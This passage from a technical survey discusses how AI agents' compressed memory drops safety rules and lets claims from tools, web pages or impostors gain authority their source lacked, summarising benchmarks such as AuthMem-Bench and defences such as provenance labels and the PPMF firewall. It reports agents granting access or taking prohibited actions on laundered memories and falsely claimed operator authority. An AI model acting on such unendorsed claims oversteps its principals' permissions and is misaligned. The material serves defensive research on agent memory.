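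The extractor only adds entries and filters out duplicates, so it never removes an instruction that no longer applies. In the billing example, it would probably store "Don't publish until I say so" and skip "Publish 2.0", because its prompt excludes instructions for the current task. The ban would then stay in the list through every later compaction, without the permission that lifted it.

### Sorting every line by type

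Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, which tell a coding agent how to work on a project, mix rules with commands, facts and notes. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, argue that one compression policy cannot suit all of these. They sort each line into one of five types:

- Constraints limit what the agent may do and must survive intact.
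- Procedures, such as test commands, may change only if they still run identically.
- Beliefs are facts the agent treats as true, and can tolerate a close paraphrase.
- Preferences are soft guidelines that a compressor can summarize or merge.
- Episodic items record past events, and a compressor can drop them.

The TypeCompact method keeps constraints and procedures word for word, shortens beliefs and preferences, and reduces past events to placeholders. A program then checks that the output contains each constraint's negation and the object it applies to. If either is missing, the program restores the original line. If there is no room, it marks the output as unsafe instead of passing it on. The smallest safe budget is therefore the combined length of all constraints and procedures.

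Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a comparison of ten strategies on 50 real configurations, which contained 622 constraints. Their results for all 50 cover only four strategies. After compression to half the original length, TypeCompact kept every constraint, while three methods that cut text by a fixed rule kept 50% to 58%. They ran the compressors based on language models on 20 of the configurations, with these results:

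| Strategy | Half length | Quarter length | Tenth of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeCompact | 100% | 95% | 80% |
| MaRS-FL | 99% | 75% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Code's summarizer | 53% | 39% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 52% | 26% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48% | 29% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 26% | 17% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 21% | 8% | 1% |

The language models lost about half of the safety rules even though the prompt told them to keep every one verbatim. After five rounds of the Claude Code compression, only 10% of the rules remained. MaRS-FL, the team's own version of a published method, distinguishes item types but scores all items on one scale. It nearly matches TypeCompact when the text is compressed to half its length but falls behind as space shrinks, so exact pinning matters most when space is tight.

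TypeCompact's 100% follows from its design, because it pins every line that the team's classifier labeled as a constraint, and the score counts only those constraints. The score therefore does not measure whether the classifier missed any. The scores are lower at a quarter and a tenth because the pinned lines no longer fit. People who judged a sample of the outputs were stricter than the automatic check, which could accept a rule that had lost a qualifier. Under their judgment, TypeCompact's score fell from 91% to 86%, and the score for keeping only the beginning of the text fell from 64% to 41%.

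Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested each component's contribution. Labeling lines before compression matters because repairing the output afterwards recovers only some of the loss. Using simple text patterns to find rules and restore them to LLMLingua-2's output raised the share of constraints kept at half length from 55% to 83%. The main comparison gives 21% for LLMLingua-2 alone, so the size of this gain is uncertain. The final check restored 27 lines during the main run. It helped most clearly with configurations whose rules and procedures nearly filled the budget. TypeCompact with the check marked 28% of those outputs as unsafe and kept every constraint in the rest. Without it, the same configurations appeared to score 100% but lost 57% of their constraints on average.

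Everything depends on the classifier, and many rules don't look like rules. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" contains no command, but an agent that forgets it may recommend a dangerous drug. Of 564 safety sentences from official drug labels, about half had this declarative form. GPT-5.4-mini recognized 62% of declarative rules as constraints, and the text patterns recognized none. Zerhoudi and colleagues therefore define a constraint by what happens when it is missing:

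margin(i) = maxₐ [P(unsafe | a, K without i) − P(unsafe | a, K)]

Here K is everything the agent knows, i is one item and a is a possible action. The margin is the largest increase in risk that removing the item would cause for any action. A language model estimates the margin in one call, and an item with a margin above 0.5 counts as a constraint. This method raised recognition of declarative rules to 90%, and average recognition across four ways of phrasing a rule to 93%.

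TypeCompact preserved the relevant drug warning in 95.5% of 200 medical scenarios, compared with 81% for the Claude summarizer. The classifier had missed all nine warnings that TypeCompact lost. Agents working from these outputs chose correctly between refusing and proceeding in 97% of cases with TypeCompact and 92.5% with the Claude summarizer. However, keeping only the beginning of the text preserved 93.5% of warnings and led to correct choices in 98% of cases. Chance could explain both differences from TypeCompact.

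On customer-service tasks for an online shop, TypeCompact raised the success rate to 38%, from 29% with the truncated policy. Its version of the policy was 70% longer than the truncated one, which may explain part of the gain. On airline tasks, its version was shorter than the truncated one, but agents still succeeded more often with it (27% compared with 15%). Agents with the full policy succeeded 34% of the time.

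### Rules that the store misses or keeps too long

Pinning requires a rule that the harness can quote, so Chen leaves implicit rules out of scope. If a user rejects three drafts because they name customers, a colleague would infer a rule, but the harness has no sentence to quote. It could suggest a wording for the user to confirm, which would turn the pattern into an explicit instruction with a known issuer.

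An extractor can also miss explicit instructions. Wang and colleagues' extractor did worst on rules about which actions the agent may take, retaining 88% of them on average and 83% on chats. Losing these rules can cause the most direct harm. The extractor reads only user messages, so it also misses a rule in a project file that the agent opened with a tool, but it keeps the web page's advice about staging out of the list for the same reason.

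A classifier that reads more sources finds more rules but also takes in more text that has no authority. Zerhoudi and colleagues partly address this by multiplying the classifier's confidence by a weight for the source, from 1.5 for system text down to 0.6 for retrieved text. A low weight makes pinning less likely but may not prevent it.

Conflicts arise when users refine their instructions. If a user first asks for all reports in English and later asks for the Madrid report in Spanish, the later instruction narrows the earlier one without cancelling it. If both are stored without dates or scopes, the model has to guess which one applies. Chen found no violations when the relevant rule was pinned among 15 others, which suggests that a moderately long list is not a problem in itself. But that test did not cover contradictory rules, which could still cause trouble.

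Expired rules are hard to detect with the usual measures. A store that never removes anything scores well on retention and has few violations, because keeping a rule improves both scores. To find expired rules, a test must include cases in which the user has lifted a restriction and the agent should now act.

### When the pinned rules no longer fit

At 47 tokens each, a hundred rules take up 4,700 tokens, so a pinned set rarely outgrows a large context window. Long policy documents and small working budgets are more likely to cause an overflow. The space available for pinned rules is also smaller than the advertised window, because the system text, tool descriptions, current request and reply must fit in the same window.

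Santos-Grueiro's design concentrates on this problem. He calls it ControlCapsule, and Chen, who developed pinning independently, cites it as SafeContext. It keeps rules in a registry outside the conversation, and each entry records the rule's issuer, scope and conditions, and the action and object it covers. Before each model call, the harness selects the rules that could apply:

A⁺ = the union of Applicable(P, X, α) over all α in C(X, q)

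P is the registry, X is the harness's record of the current state, q is the request, and C(X, q) is the set of actions available to the agent. The harness builds the prompt before the model chooses an action, so it includes every rule that applies to any action in C(X, q). For example, it includes the ban on publishing if the billing agent has a publishing tool, and omits a rule about email if the agent can't send email.

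Part of the budget is reserved only for the selected rules. If the rules don't fit, the harness must not shorten them. It can split the task, request more space, refer the matter to a person or block actions with outside effects.

To test this, Santos-Grueiro built 48 cases with varying rules and budgets. With plain pinning and no check, the harness called the model with some active rules missing in 25 cases, or 20 when given extra space. When the harness checked that the complete set fit, it stopped in the same 25 cases. Neither this method nor ControlCapsule ever continued with rules missing, but ControlCapsule stopped in 27 or 31 cases, depending on its format, because its extra fields take up space. Santos-Grueiro reports no measured advantage for ControlCapsule over pinning the active rules exactly and checking that they fit. The simpler method is therefore the better starting point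 for most developers.

Santos-Grueiro's test of agents' behaviour doesn't settle how much harm missing rules cause. Across 90 runs with five models, no agent proposed an unsafe action, although truncation had removed or damaged the rule in 20 of those runs. His results may differ from Chen's because the final requests in his test didn't ask for the forbidden action and the tool descriptions still contained hints of the policy.

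Splitting a task can put a rule in one part and the work it governs in another. When Zerhoudi and colleagues divided 200 configurations by topic, this happened in 40% of them. Copying each rule into every part where it applies eliminated the problem. The copies added 14.5% to the text on average and nothing in the median case, but in the worst case they more than tripled its length.

### Who can lift a pinned rule

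Rules can end, so the harness needs a way to accept changes to them, but someone other than the operator can fake a change. In Chen's tests, violations with pinned rules rose from zero to 17% when recent text included a false claim of operator authority. Adding a statement that only the operator could change the pinned rules lowered the rate to 10%.

Better wording cannot close this gap completely, because an impostor can write the same sentence as the operator. Anyone who learns a password or official phrasing in the model's prompt can copy that too. The model can judge whether a claim is plausible, but it cannot confirm from the text alone who wrote it.

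The harness, however, can identify which channel delivered each message. Santos-Grueiro makes it a design rule that a text's authority comes from its recorded source, so an untrusted document stays untrusted even if its own text labels it system policy. Chen likewise concludes that changes to pinned rules need a separate, trusted channel from the operator. In the billing example, the harness should lift the ban on publishing only after confirming that the permission came from the user's account. Storing such approvals outside the prompt also lets a program check them before the agent acts.

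## Finding out when stored claims gain authority their source lacked

A harness can verify who sent each message but lose that information when it consolidates the conversation into memory. A stored claim may then lead the agent to take actions that the claim's source had no power to authorize. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthMem-Bench, a benchmark that measures how often this authority collapse occurs and whether agents act on it.

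### How a report becomes the user's word

In one of the benchmark's conversations, a user asks an airline's agent about the cancellation policy for a reservation. The agent looks it up, and the tool returns the policy plus a sentence saying that, according to a third-party report, the user's home city is Asterhaven. The user never confirms this. In a second version, the tool returns only the policy, and the user mentions living in Asterhaven. Authority collapse then happens in four steps.

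1. The harness gives the conversation to the compressor, with the role of every message intact.
2. The compressor stores the same memory in both cases: "The user's home city is Asterhaven."
3. In a later task, the user asks for something that requires the home city, such as a profile update, without naming the city.
4. The agent takes the city from memory and makes the update.

The user supplied the city in only one of the two conversations, but the agent now treats it as the user's word in both.

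Zhan and colleagues express the error as a relation between two sets of uses. Let p be the claim, H the history and m the stored memory. The label ℓ*(p, H) is the authority that the claim has in that history, given its source and any endorsement by the user. Π(ℓ) is the set of uses that a label ℓ permits, and Π̂(m) is the set of uses that the wording of the memory implies. A *false authority upgrade* occurs when

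Π̂(m) ⊈ Π(ℓ*(p, H))

An upgrade occurs when the memory implies at least one use that the source does not permit. In the Asterhaven example, the memory implies that an agent may both mention the third-party report and change the user's profile, but the source permits only mentioning it. If the compressor stores nothing about the claim, Zhan and colleagues count that as an omission, not an upgrade.

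A stored claim can meet this condition even if it is true and nobody planted it. The web page's advice against staging, record 5 of the billing example, may be correct and well meant. If it is stored as "staging is unnecessary", the agent may skip staging because the advice reads like a settled rule. The agent can instead raise the advice when it plans a release if the record says "a web page advised skipping staging".

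Record 6 shows that a stored claim can gain authority even when it is attributed to the right source. The memory "the user approved version 2.0" is true, but it also seems to permit publication.

### Changing only the source

To isolate the effect of a claim's source, Zhan and colleagues inserted a short episode into each of 50 customer-service conversations, of which 30 were successful agent runs and 20 were synthetic. The episode consists of a request, a tool call, its result and a reply. In the unauthorized version, the claim appears in the tool result or the assistant's reply, and the user never adopts it. In the authorized version, the user states the same claim. The rest of the conversation and the later task are the same in both versions.

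They repeated this for seven kinds of transition, such as from a third-party report to a fact about the user, which gave 350 matched pairs. Each claim contains an invented value, like the city of Asterhaven, and the later request leaves that value out, so an agent that uses the value must have taken it from memory.

Each compressor paired one of seven models with one of seven prompts. Five prompts adapt the instructions of widely used memory systems: two versions of Mem0, and one each of LangMem, Graphiti and Letta. The other two are a Mem0-style baseline and a minimal prompt that asks only for durable, useful information. Each of the 49 combinations processed all 700 histories once. GPT-5.6-Luna then judged whether the memories contained the claim and whether they kept the wording that limited its use.

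At least one upgrade occurred across the 350 histories in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the rates in those 48 ranged from 2.6% to 44.3%. The exception, GPT-5.5 with the older Mem0 prompt, retained none of the 350 unauthorized claims, so it had nothing to upgrade. The table pools all 49 combinations.

| Source of the claim | What the memory must not turn it into | Kept | Upgraded | Upgraded, as a share of those kept |
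|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party report | A fact about the user | 55% | 39% | 72% |
| External procedure | A standing rule | 40% | 34% | 86% |
| Unendorsed claim | An operational fact | 21% | 17% | 78% |
| User and tool evidence mixed | An unqualified fact or rule | 19% | 16% | 83% |
| Assistant's suggestion | The user's decision | 27% | 13% | 47% |
| External suggestion | The user's preference | 16% | 3% | 21% |
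| Tool observation | The user's intention | 3% | 2% | 70% |
| All | | 26% | 18% | 68% |

The web page's advice about staging is most like the external procedures in the second row. Compressors kept 40% of these procedures and wrote 86% of those they kept as rules, with no sign of where they came from.

The judge's errors probably have little effect on the averages. A second model judged 8,686 cases, selected to include many difficult ones, and its verdicts matched the first judge's in 85% of them. A third model judged the cases where the two differed. Using the majority verdict changed the average upgrade rate only from 17.8% to 18.0%. However, all three judges were language models and could share a bias.

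### Why the average understates the problem

The 17.8% average looks moderate because compressors left out 74% of the unauthorized claims. They upgraded about two thirds of the claims they kept. Leaving a claim out prevents the upgrade, but it also discards information the agent could have used as context, and it gives no protection if someone later changes the prompt so that compressors keep more.

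A claim's source affects whether compressors keep it. They retained 61.5% of the claims when the user had stated them, more than twice the share for other sources. But the results for each prompt show that choosing which claims to keep and attributing them correctly are separate abilities.

| Prompt | Kept | Upgraded | Upgraded, as a share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, older version | 8% | 8% | 95% |
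| Baseline in the style of Mem0 | 17% | 16% | 96% |
| Minimal | 25% | 22% | 85% |
| Letta | 30% | 22% | 73% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 24% | 72% |
| Mem0, newer version | 34% | 17% | 50% |
| LangMem | 34% | 16% | 47% |

The older Mem0 prompt is the safest by upgrade rate alone. Its instructions are to store only what user and assistant messages contain, so most claims from tools never reach memory, but nearly all the tool claims that are stored lose their source. The newer Mem0 prompt and LangMem's prompt keep four times as many unauthorized claims and preserve the source of about half of them. These two also have the most explicit instructions about attribution or uncertainty. The newer Mem0 prompt includes an instruction to attribute information correctly, and LangMem's includes one to add a caveat to anything uncertain or reported.

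To separate omission from attribution, Zhan and colleagues marked the relevant claim in each history and told the compressor to store it. Compared with the minimal prompt, this raised the share of unauthorized claims kept from 25.3% to 83.5%, and the share upgraded from 21.6% to 55.8%. Many claims omitted under the minimal prompt were therefore upgraded when the compressor had to store them. However, the share of kept claims that were upgraded fell from 85% to 67%, so the compressors handled the newly kept claims somewhat better than the ones they had chosen to keep themselves. In the Asterhaven case, for example, GPT-5.5 omitted the claim under the minimal prompt but kept the reference to a third-party report when it had to store the claim.

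A further instruction told the compressor to preserve who made each claim, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it. Upgrades fell to 9.9%, while retention hardly changed, at 82.5%. The improvement varied between models, and GPT-5.4 mini still upgraded 29.7% of the claims.

The prompt matters more in Zhan and colleagues' results than they suggest when they conclude that the main vulnerability lies in the underlying model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average upgrade rate with the seven ordinary prompts (30.4%) but the lowest with the instruction about sources (0.6%). Across the 49 combinations, the model accounts for 63% of the variation in upgrades, but the prompt accounts for 66% of the variation in how many claims survive with their source intact. A developer who cannot change the model can still gain a great deal by asking for attribution. The 9.9% may be optimistic for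 ordinary use, though, because the test also identified which claim mattered.

### From prompts to working products

AuthMem-Bench adapts the prompts of memory products but does not run the products. Every compressor processes a conversation in one pass and returns at most 16 short texts. Each text has a type, such as "fact" or "rule", but no field for the source, so any source information must go in the text itself. A product that stores metadata separately, or compares new memories with old ones, could do better or worse than its prompt does here.

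The benchmark also gives every compressor a history with correct role labels. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) reports that some harnesses' own code loses the speaker's identity when it turns typed messages into plain text, before the summarizer runs.

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested the actual Mem0 and LangMem software on a smaller problem. An agent decided on access requests using a clearance level stored in memory. Early in each conversation, someone mentioned that Alice had been promoted to administrator. Her promotion had since ended, but in four of the conversations nobody said so. In all four, both products stored the promotion as an unqualified, current fact, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. When the conversation included the correction, both products updated the memory and the agent granted none.

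Kwon also tried Zep, a hosted service that stores facts as links in a graph. With 12 invented people, Zep removed the attribution from all 12 attributed claims and turned 11 of 12 rumours into flat statements. It never turned claims containing "probably" into flat statements. These scenarios are small and were constructed by a single author, so they show that working products lose sources, but not how often this happens in everyday use.

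A larger study, *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026), found a related loss. It compared statements such as "I am working at Corvida", which suggests that the job may be temporary, with "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, three models rewrote the first form as the second and left the second unchanged. They never did the reverse. The same one-way change occurred in Mem0, Graphiti and Letta. The wording also affected decisions in one test, where a model acted without asking the user on 64% of notes with "works" and 40% of notes with "is working".

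### Whether agents act on the stored claim

An upgraded memory does harm only if an agent uses it. In the second part of AuthMem-Bench, Zhan and colleagues skipped consolidation and gave the memory to the same seven models, now acting as agents, along with the later request and the tools to carry it out. An action counted only if the agent called the specified tool with exactly the specified inputs, so a program could score it without a judge. The same action was prohibited after the unauthorized history and required after the authorized one.

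| What the agent received | Prohibited action taken | Permitted action taken |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0% | 0% |
| The claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The same, with a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |

The first row confirms that the memory caused the actions, since no agent guessed an invented value. The two rates in the second row are nearly equal because of the design. Zhan and colleagues call a memory without its source *washed*, and the washed memory is the same text for both histories, so an agent has no basis for treating them differently. The informative result is that agents acted on a washed memory about half the time instead of asking the user.

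The warning in the third row reduced both rates by the same amount because it made agents more cautious in general without identifying which claims deserved caution.

Agents had the information to tell the cases apart only in the last row, and they made limited use of it. A memory there might begin "A third-party report says" for the unauthorized history and "The user stated" for the authorized one. The gap between permitted and prohibited actions grew to only 13 percentage points. Attribution helped most when an outside suggestion could be mistaken for a user's preference. Prohibited actions fell from 48% to 19% in those cases, but only from 68% to 63% when the assistant's own suggestion could be mistaken for the user's decision.

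The agents' instructions partly explain this weak effect. They allowed agents to fill in missing details from memory only as far as its wording allowed, but did not specify which sources could authorize an action. An agent that read "A third-party report says that the user's home city is Asterhaven" could recognize the source and still consider the report good enough for the task. The 40.5% therefore includes cases where the agent applied a different standard from the benchmark's. When Zhan and colleagues stated the standard and attached explicit labels, far fewer agents took the prohibited action.

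### Confidence is not permission

Kwon's experiments suggest another reason why attribution in prose has so little effect. Kwon put the same false claim about Alice into an agent's memory in several wordings, without using a memory product. When the claim was simply that her clearance was "admin", each of the five models granted 81% of requests. When the claim was attributed to a user, the rate stayed at 79% to 81% in four models and fell to 47% in Claude Haiku 4.5. A false reference to an official record left the rate at 81% in all five.

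Hedged wording had a much larger effect. When the memory said that Alice was "probably" an administrator, the two Claude models granted nothing and the other three granted 24% to 40%. But "reportedly" worked no better than a flat statement in four of the five models. The agents discounted claims least when the wording presented them as someone else's report, and AuthMem-Bench's attributed memories use this kind of wording.

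Kwon recommends that compressors preserve a speaker's tentative wording, and a prompt to do this cut wrong grants from 45% to 10% in a small test. Preserving hedges would help with rumours and outdated facts, but it cannot replace a record of authority, because a hedge makes the agent doubt whether the claim is true. The web page's advice about staging may be firmly worded and correct, so a compressor that added "probably" would misreport it.

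### Who can authorize what

AuthMem-Bench determines a claim's authority from the message's role alone. Claims in user messages authorize the later action. Claims in assistant messages count as attested, so the agent may cite them but not treat them as the user's intention. Claims in tool messages count as unendorsed and can serve only as context unless the user approves them. This fixed rule makes hundreds of cases easy to score, but a real deployment would need exceptions for both tools and users.

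Tool messages can contain almost anything. In the billing example, the verification tool's pass (record 4) and the web page's advice (record 5) are both tool results, so the benchmark's rule would put them on the same level, below a suggestion the agent made up itself. Zhan and colleagues recognize that the right policy depends on the deployment. Under their general definition, a calendar tool's output can establish that a time slot is free, but not that the user wants to book it. They also note that trusted tools could have their own label. Under such a policy, some of the benchmark's upgrades would be legitimate, especially those that turn a tool's claim into an operational fact.

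User messages also vary in authority. People are authoritative about where they live, but not about their own access rights. In Kwon's access task, a user's remark about a promotion should not give Alice any privileges, but AuthMem-Bench's rule would treat the remark as authorized. Users also paste in text by other people. Each user statement in AuthMem-Bench authorizes exactly the action that follows, so the results don't cover genuine but narrow permissions like record 6.

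*SAFE-Mem* (2026), a design for agent memory, limits each memory's authority according to its source. The agent's user can give permission, an external document can only describe something, and a statement by another participant in a conversation can only support the claim that the participant said it. A document's request that the agent remember something has no more authority than the rest of the document. The design also records what kind of claim each memory is and how far it applies, so a user's description of a fact is not treated as permission just because the user could have given it.

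### When a memory loses its role as evidence

A memory can also lose track of its sources in ways that cause wrong answers rather than unauthorized actions. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this problem in question answering in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*. For example, an agent asked how many screenplays Joanna has written may have separate snippets in memory about a first screenplay, a later project and a recent work. If the memory doesn't record what each snippet refers to, the agent may count one screenplay several times because it was mentioned at different stages. Jin and colleagues call the underlying loss *provenance-role collapse*, in which the memory no longer distinguishes original evidence from inferences, or a new object from another mention of an old one.

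Their system, MemIR, stores three kinds of item separately. *Spans* hold the exact words of the conversation. *Cues*, such as names and dates, help the agent find things. *Claims* are statements that the agent may use as facts. Each cue or claim x must link to at least one span:

∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S

Here sup(x) is the set of spans that support x, and S is the set of all spans. When a search finds a span or a cue, MemIR passes on the claims linked to it and discards results that have no linked claim. The answering model receives each claim with its evidence and dates. In one example, the search returns both an earlier plan for 3 PM and a later change to 4 PM. MemIR presents the change as direct evidence and the earlier plan as history, and the model answers 4 PM.

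On BEAM-100K, a benchmark of 400 questions about very long dialogues, MemIR scored 48.3 on average, compared with 40.7 for the best of five other memory systems. It also scored higher on questions with contradictory evidence (32.3 compared with 20.6). On LoCoMo, another benchmark, MemIR led on most kinds of question but not on those that combine several facts. A language model judged 70.2% of its answers to those questions correct, compared with 74.8% for the best competitor. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning across claims still depends on the model that writes the answer, and that creating the separate items takes extra computation.

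MemIR's support rule governs whether a claim may serve as a fact, not what the agent may do because of it. "Staging is unnecessary" would satisfy the rule because the web page's exact words support it. An agent could then cite its evidence correctly and still skip staging without the user's approval. The link to the original words is still useful, because if each span also records its speaker, a program can trace the claim back to the web page before the agent acts on it.

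## Attaching source and permitted use to each memory

In AuthMem-Bench, agents often acted on a third-party report even when the stored sentence named its source. The harness can instead record the source and the uses it permits in an *authority label*, a structured field next to the sentence. A program can read the label too, so the harness can check it before a tool runs without relying on the model to interpret the wording.

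### What to store

A memory needs a source, a derivation, its permitted uses and any endorsement, in addition to its text. The table shows these fields for three records from the billing example, assuming that the operator accepts the verification tool's signature checks.

| Field | Verification pass (record 4) | Advice against staging (record 5) | Staging permission (record 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
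| Source | The verification tool | A web page | The user |
| Derivation | A check of version 2.0 with key K | The page's text | The user's message |
| Permitted uses | Supporting the claim that 2.0 is genuine | Context when planning the release | Deploying 2.0 to staging |
| Endorsement | The operator accepts the tool for signatures | None | Not needed |

The source is whoever or whatever supplied the content. The derivation lists the items the compressor used to produce the stored text. The difference matters when a compressor merges records, such as combining records 4 and 6 into "2.0 is verified and cleared for staging". The new memory derives from two records with different sources, and each record supports only half of the sentence.

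In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium published the PROV data model, a standard vocabulary for such histories. PROV distinguishes entities (such as messages and memories), activities (such as a compaction), and agents (the people or programs responsible for them). In the merged example, the compaction *used* records 4 and 6, and the new memory has a *wasGeneratedBy* link to the compaction and a *wasDerivedFrom* link to each record. PROV does not specify which tool calls a memory can justify, so the harness also needs a policy that maps sources to permitted uses.

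A user's endorsement changes a memory's permitted use but not its source. If the user reads the web page's advice and replies "Agreed, skip staging", the agent may skip staging. The harness should add a link to the user's reply but leave the source field alone, because the advice still came from a web page. In AuthMem-Bench, Zhan and colleagues likewise record the passages that establish each claim's content separately from any passage in which the user authorizes the later action.

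These fields should stay separate rather than be combined into a single trust score, because truth, reliability and authority are different properties. Truth concerns whether version 2.1 fails its database test, reliability concerns how often the test tool gives the right answer, and authority concerns whether the agent may deploy 2.1. Even a perfect test tool has no authority over deployment. The user may misremember version numbers and still be the only one who can permit publication. With a single score, a sufficiently accurate tool would eventually outrank the user. Zhan and colleagues likewise treat their labels as permissions, not as a ranking of truth or confidence, and even their "authorized" label leaves separate privacy and confirmation rules in force.

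### Combining the labels of several sources

A summary usually draws on many messages, so the harness needs a rule for combining their labels. Computer security has had such rules since the 1970s. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) arranges labels in a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two labels have a well-defined combination, and allows information to flow only in certain directions. Denning was mainly concerned with secrecy. In 1977 Kenneth Biba applied similar ideas to integrity, to stop unreliable content from altering trusted content. Under one of Biba's policies, a program's integrity level drops to the lowest level of anything it has read. If a compressor followed this policy, anything it wrote after reading a web page could be trusted no more than that page.

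If a claim needs two sources, it should permit only the uses that both allow:

Π(combined) = Π(ℓ₁) ∩ Π(ℓ₂)

As before, Π(ℓ) is the set of uses that ℓ permits. For any two labels, neither set need contain the other. The verification tool can support the claim that 2.0 is genuine, and the user can permit a deployment, but neither can do both. If records 4 and 6 were merged under a single label, the merged memory would permit neither use, because the two sets have no uses in common.

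The simplest policy gives the whole summary the label of its least trusted input. This is safe as long as the input labels are correct, but it soon becomes restrictive. If each of 20 turns independently has a 5% chance of containing untrusted content, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that the whole summary is labeled untrusted, including anything the user said. The next summary inherits that label when it absorbs the previous one, so the chance rises to 87% after 40 turns. Researchers call this buildup of restrictive labels *label creep*.

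Labeling each claim separately avoids most of it. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, give the following rule for a claim q in a memory m:

auth(q, m) ≤ min { auth(o) : o ∈ supp(q) }

The set supp(q) contains the observations that support the claim, and auth is their level of authority. A claim can have no more authority than the supporting observation with the least authority, unless the platform records an event that raises the claim's authority, such as a user's confirmation. Under this rule, the staging permission keeps the user's authority even if the compressor read it alongside the web page.

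The rule depends on finding the right supports. If a model wrongly attributes the advice against staging to the user's message, the advice gains the user's authority. A single label for the whole summary would have prevented that error. Taking the minimum can also be too strict. If the user and a web page both state that customers need version 2.0, the minimum would lower the authority of the user's own statement because a web page repeated it. AuthMem-Bench avoids this by labeling a claim according to the source that fully establishes it, regardless of who repeats it later. The minimum is suitable when a claim needs its sources jointly, but the harness can use the higher label when either source would be enough alone.

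The word "completely" matters when different sources each supply a part. If the user asks for a deployment to the usual server and the server's address comes from a web page, the user has authorized a deployment, but not to that address.

A harness can also summarize each trust level separately, for example the user's messages in one summary and tool results in another. The compressor that summarizes the user's messages never reads the web page, so it can't include the page's advice. But separation breaks references such as "Use the second one," which can't be understood without the tool result that listed the versions. The choice of 2.0 also depends on a tool result, so a summary of user messages alone would omit the reason for it.

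*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes another, earlier approach called permissive information-flow analysis. It estimates which inputs influenced the output and keeps only their labels. This reduces label creep, but a wrong estimate can remove a label that was needed. The agent may then act without permission, whereas an unnecessary label only makes it ask for permission it already has.

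### What labels change in an agent's behaviour

Zhan and colleagues also ran AuthMem-Bench's action test on the same seven models with labels attached to the memories. They labeled the user's claims "authorized", the assistant's "attested" and those from tools "unendorsed". For comparison, the first row gives the earlier result without labels.

| What the agent received | Prohibited action taken | Permitted action taken |
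|---|---|---|
| The claim without its source or a label | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim without its source, with the correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source in the sentence and the correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| The least trusted label from the whole history | 5.1% | 5.1% |

Correct labels removed most prohibited actions without reducing permitted ones. Under the restrictive policy in the last row, every memory became "unendorsed" because every history contained a tool message, and agents stopped taking permitted actions as well as prohibited ones. The policy's 5.1% rate of prohibited actions is similar to the 5.8% in the row above, but an agent under this policy can hardly use its memory to act.

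GPT-5.4 mini was a large exception to the averages. When the labels were correct but the text did not name the source, it took the prohibited action in 33.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% to 1.7% for the other six models. Naming the source in the text as well lowered its rate to 13.4%. It also acted in about 35% of cases when every memory was "unendorsed". The labels were only information in the prompt, so a model could disregard them and still act.

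The benchmark supplied the correct labels in that test. In a separate test, Zhan and colleagues had a pipeline assign the labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories from the full conversation. Qwen3.7-Max then picked the message that mainly supported each memory, and a fixed rule, not the model, converted that message's role into a label for the memory's permitted use. The labels matched the reference labels for 98.7% of 4,453 memories, were too permissive for 0.6%, and were too restrictive for 0.7%.

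Without labels, the agent took the prohibited action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%). With the predicted labels, it never did, and the number of permitted actions hardly changed (139 and 140 of 350). On the 70 pairs that Zhan and colleagues had kept out of development, prohibited actions fell from 10 to none, and permitted actions stayed at 20.

This is a strong result for one pipeline, but it doesn't establish a rate of zero elsewhere. The 350 cases come from 50 base conversations. If those conversations are the independent units, a true rate of up to about 7% would still be compatible with observing zero. Zhan and colleagues also chose Gemini 3.1 Pro as the acting model because it did best with labels in validation, so a pipeline built on GPT-5.4 mini would probably do worse.

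Labels also can't restore a memory the compressor never wrote. It kept the user's statement in only 256 of the 350 authorized histories, so in the other 94 there was nothing to label. Better labels could not have raised the 40% success rate in those cases.

### Carrying a label through rewrites and sessions

The AuthMem-Bench pipeline assigned its labels while it still had the original conversation, but memories often go through further rewrites in sessions that no longer have the original messages. Three systems from 2026 address this problem. Xu and colleagues built the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), which they also call a non-amplification firewall because a rewrite must not increase a source's authority. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) presents a memory store that records which entries each new entry came from. Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, an auditing tool that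 traces the influence of outside content on an agent's actions.

| | PPMF | MemLineage | NeuroTaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores with a memory | Source, trust level, history of rewrites, risk labels and a flag for outside origin | Writer, signature, trust level, parent entries and the strength of each link | The source event and a confidence score |
| How the label survives a rewrite | The platform sets it, and the model that rewrites the text can't edit it | The new entry inherits the least trusted label among its strongly linked parents | The auditor compares the later action with the original source |
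| How it reaches a new session | As metadata in the memory record | Inside the signed entry | As metadata, with a saved graph of earlier events |
| Where it takes effect | Before a tool call | Before a tool call | In an audit after the run |

### PPMF: matching authority to risk

PPMF ranks sources from least to most trusted: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. The model that writes a memory controls only the memory's text. If it writes "the user confirmed this", the trust level stays the same, because PPMF takes confirmations from events in the user interface. Reading content through a trusted tool doesn't raise its trust level either. When a reliable browser fetches a web page, the result keeps the label "external".

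Before each tool call, PPMF takes three steps:

1. It assigns the call a risk class. Reading requires at least external content, and navigation requires user history. Purchases, changes to credentials and other outside effects require a user's confirmation.
2. It finds the memories that support the call, first through explicit identifiers and otherwise by matching inputs such as an account, file or address. If several memories match, it keeps them all.
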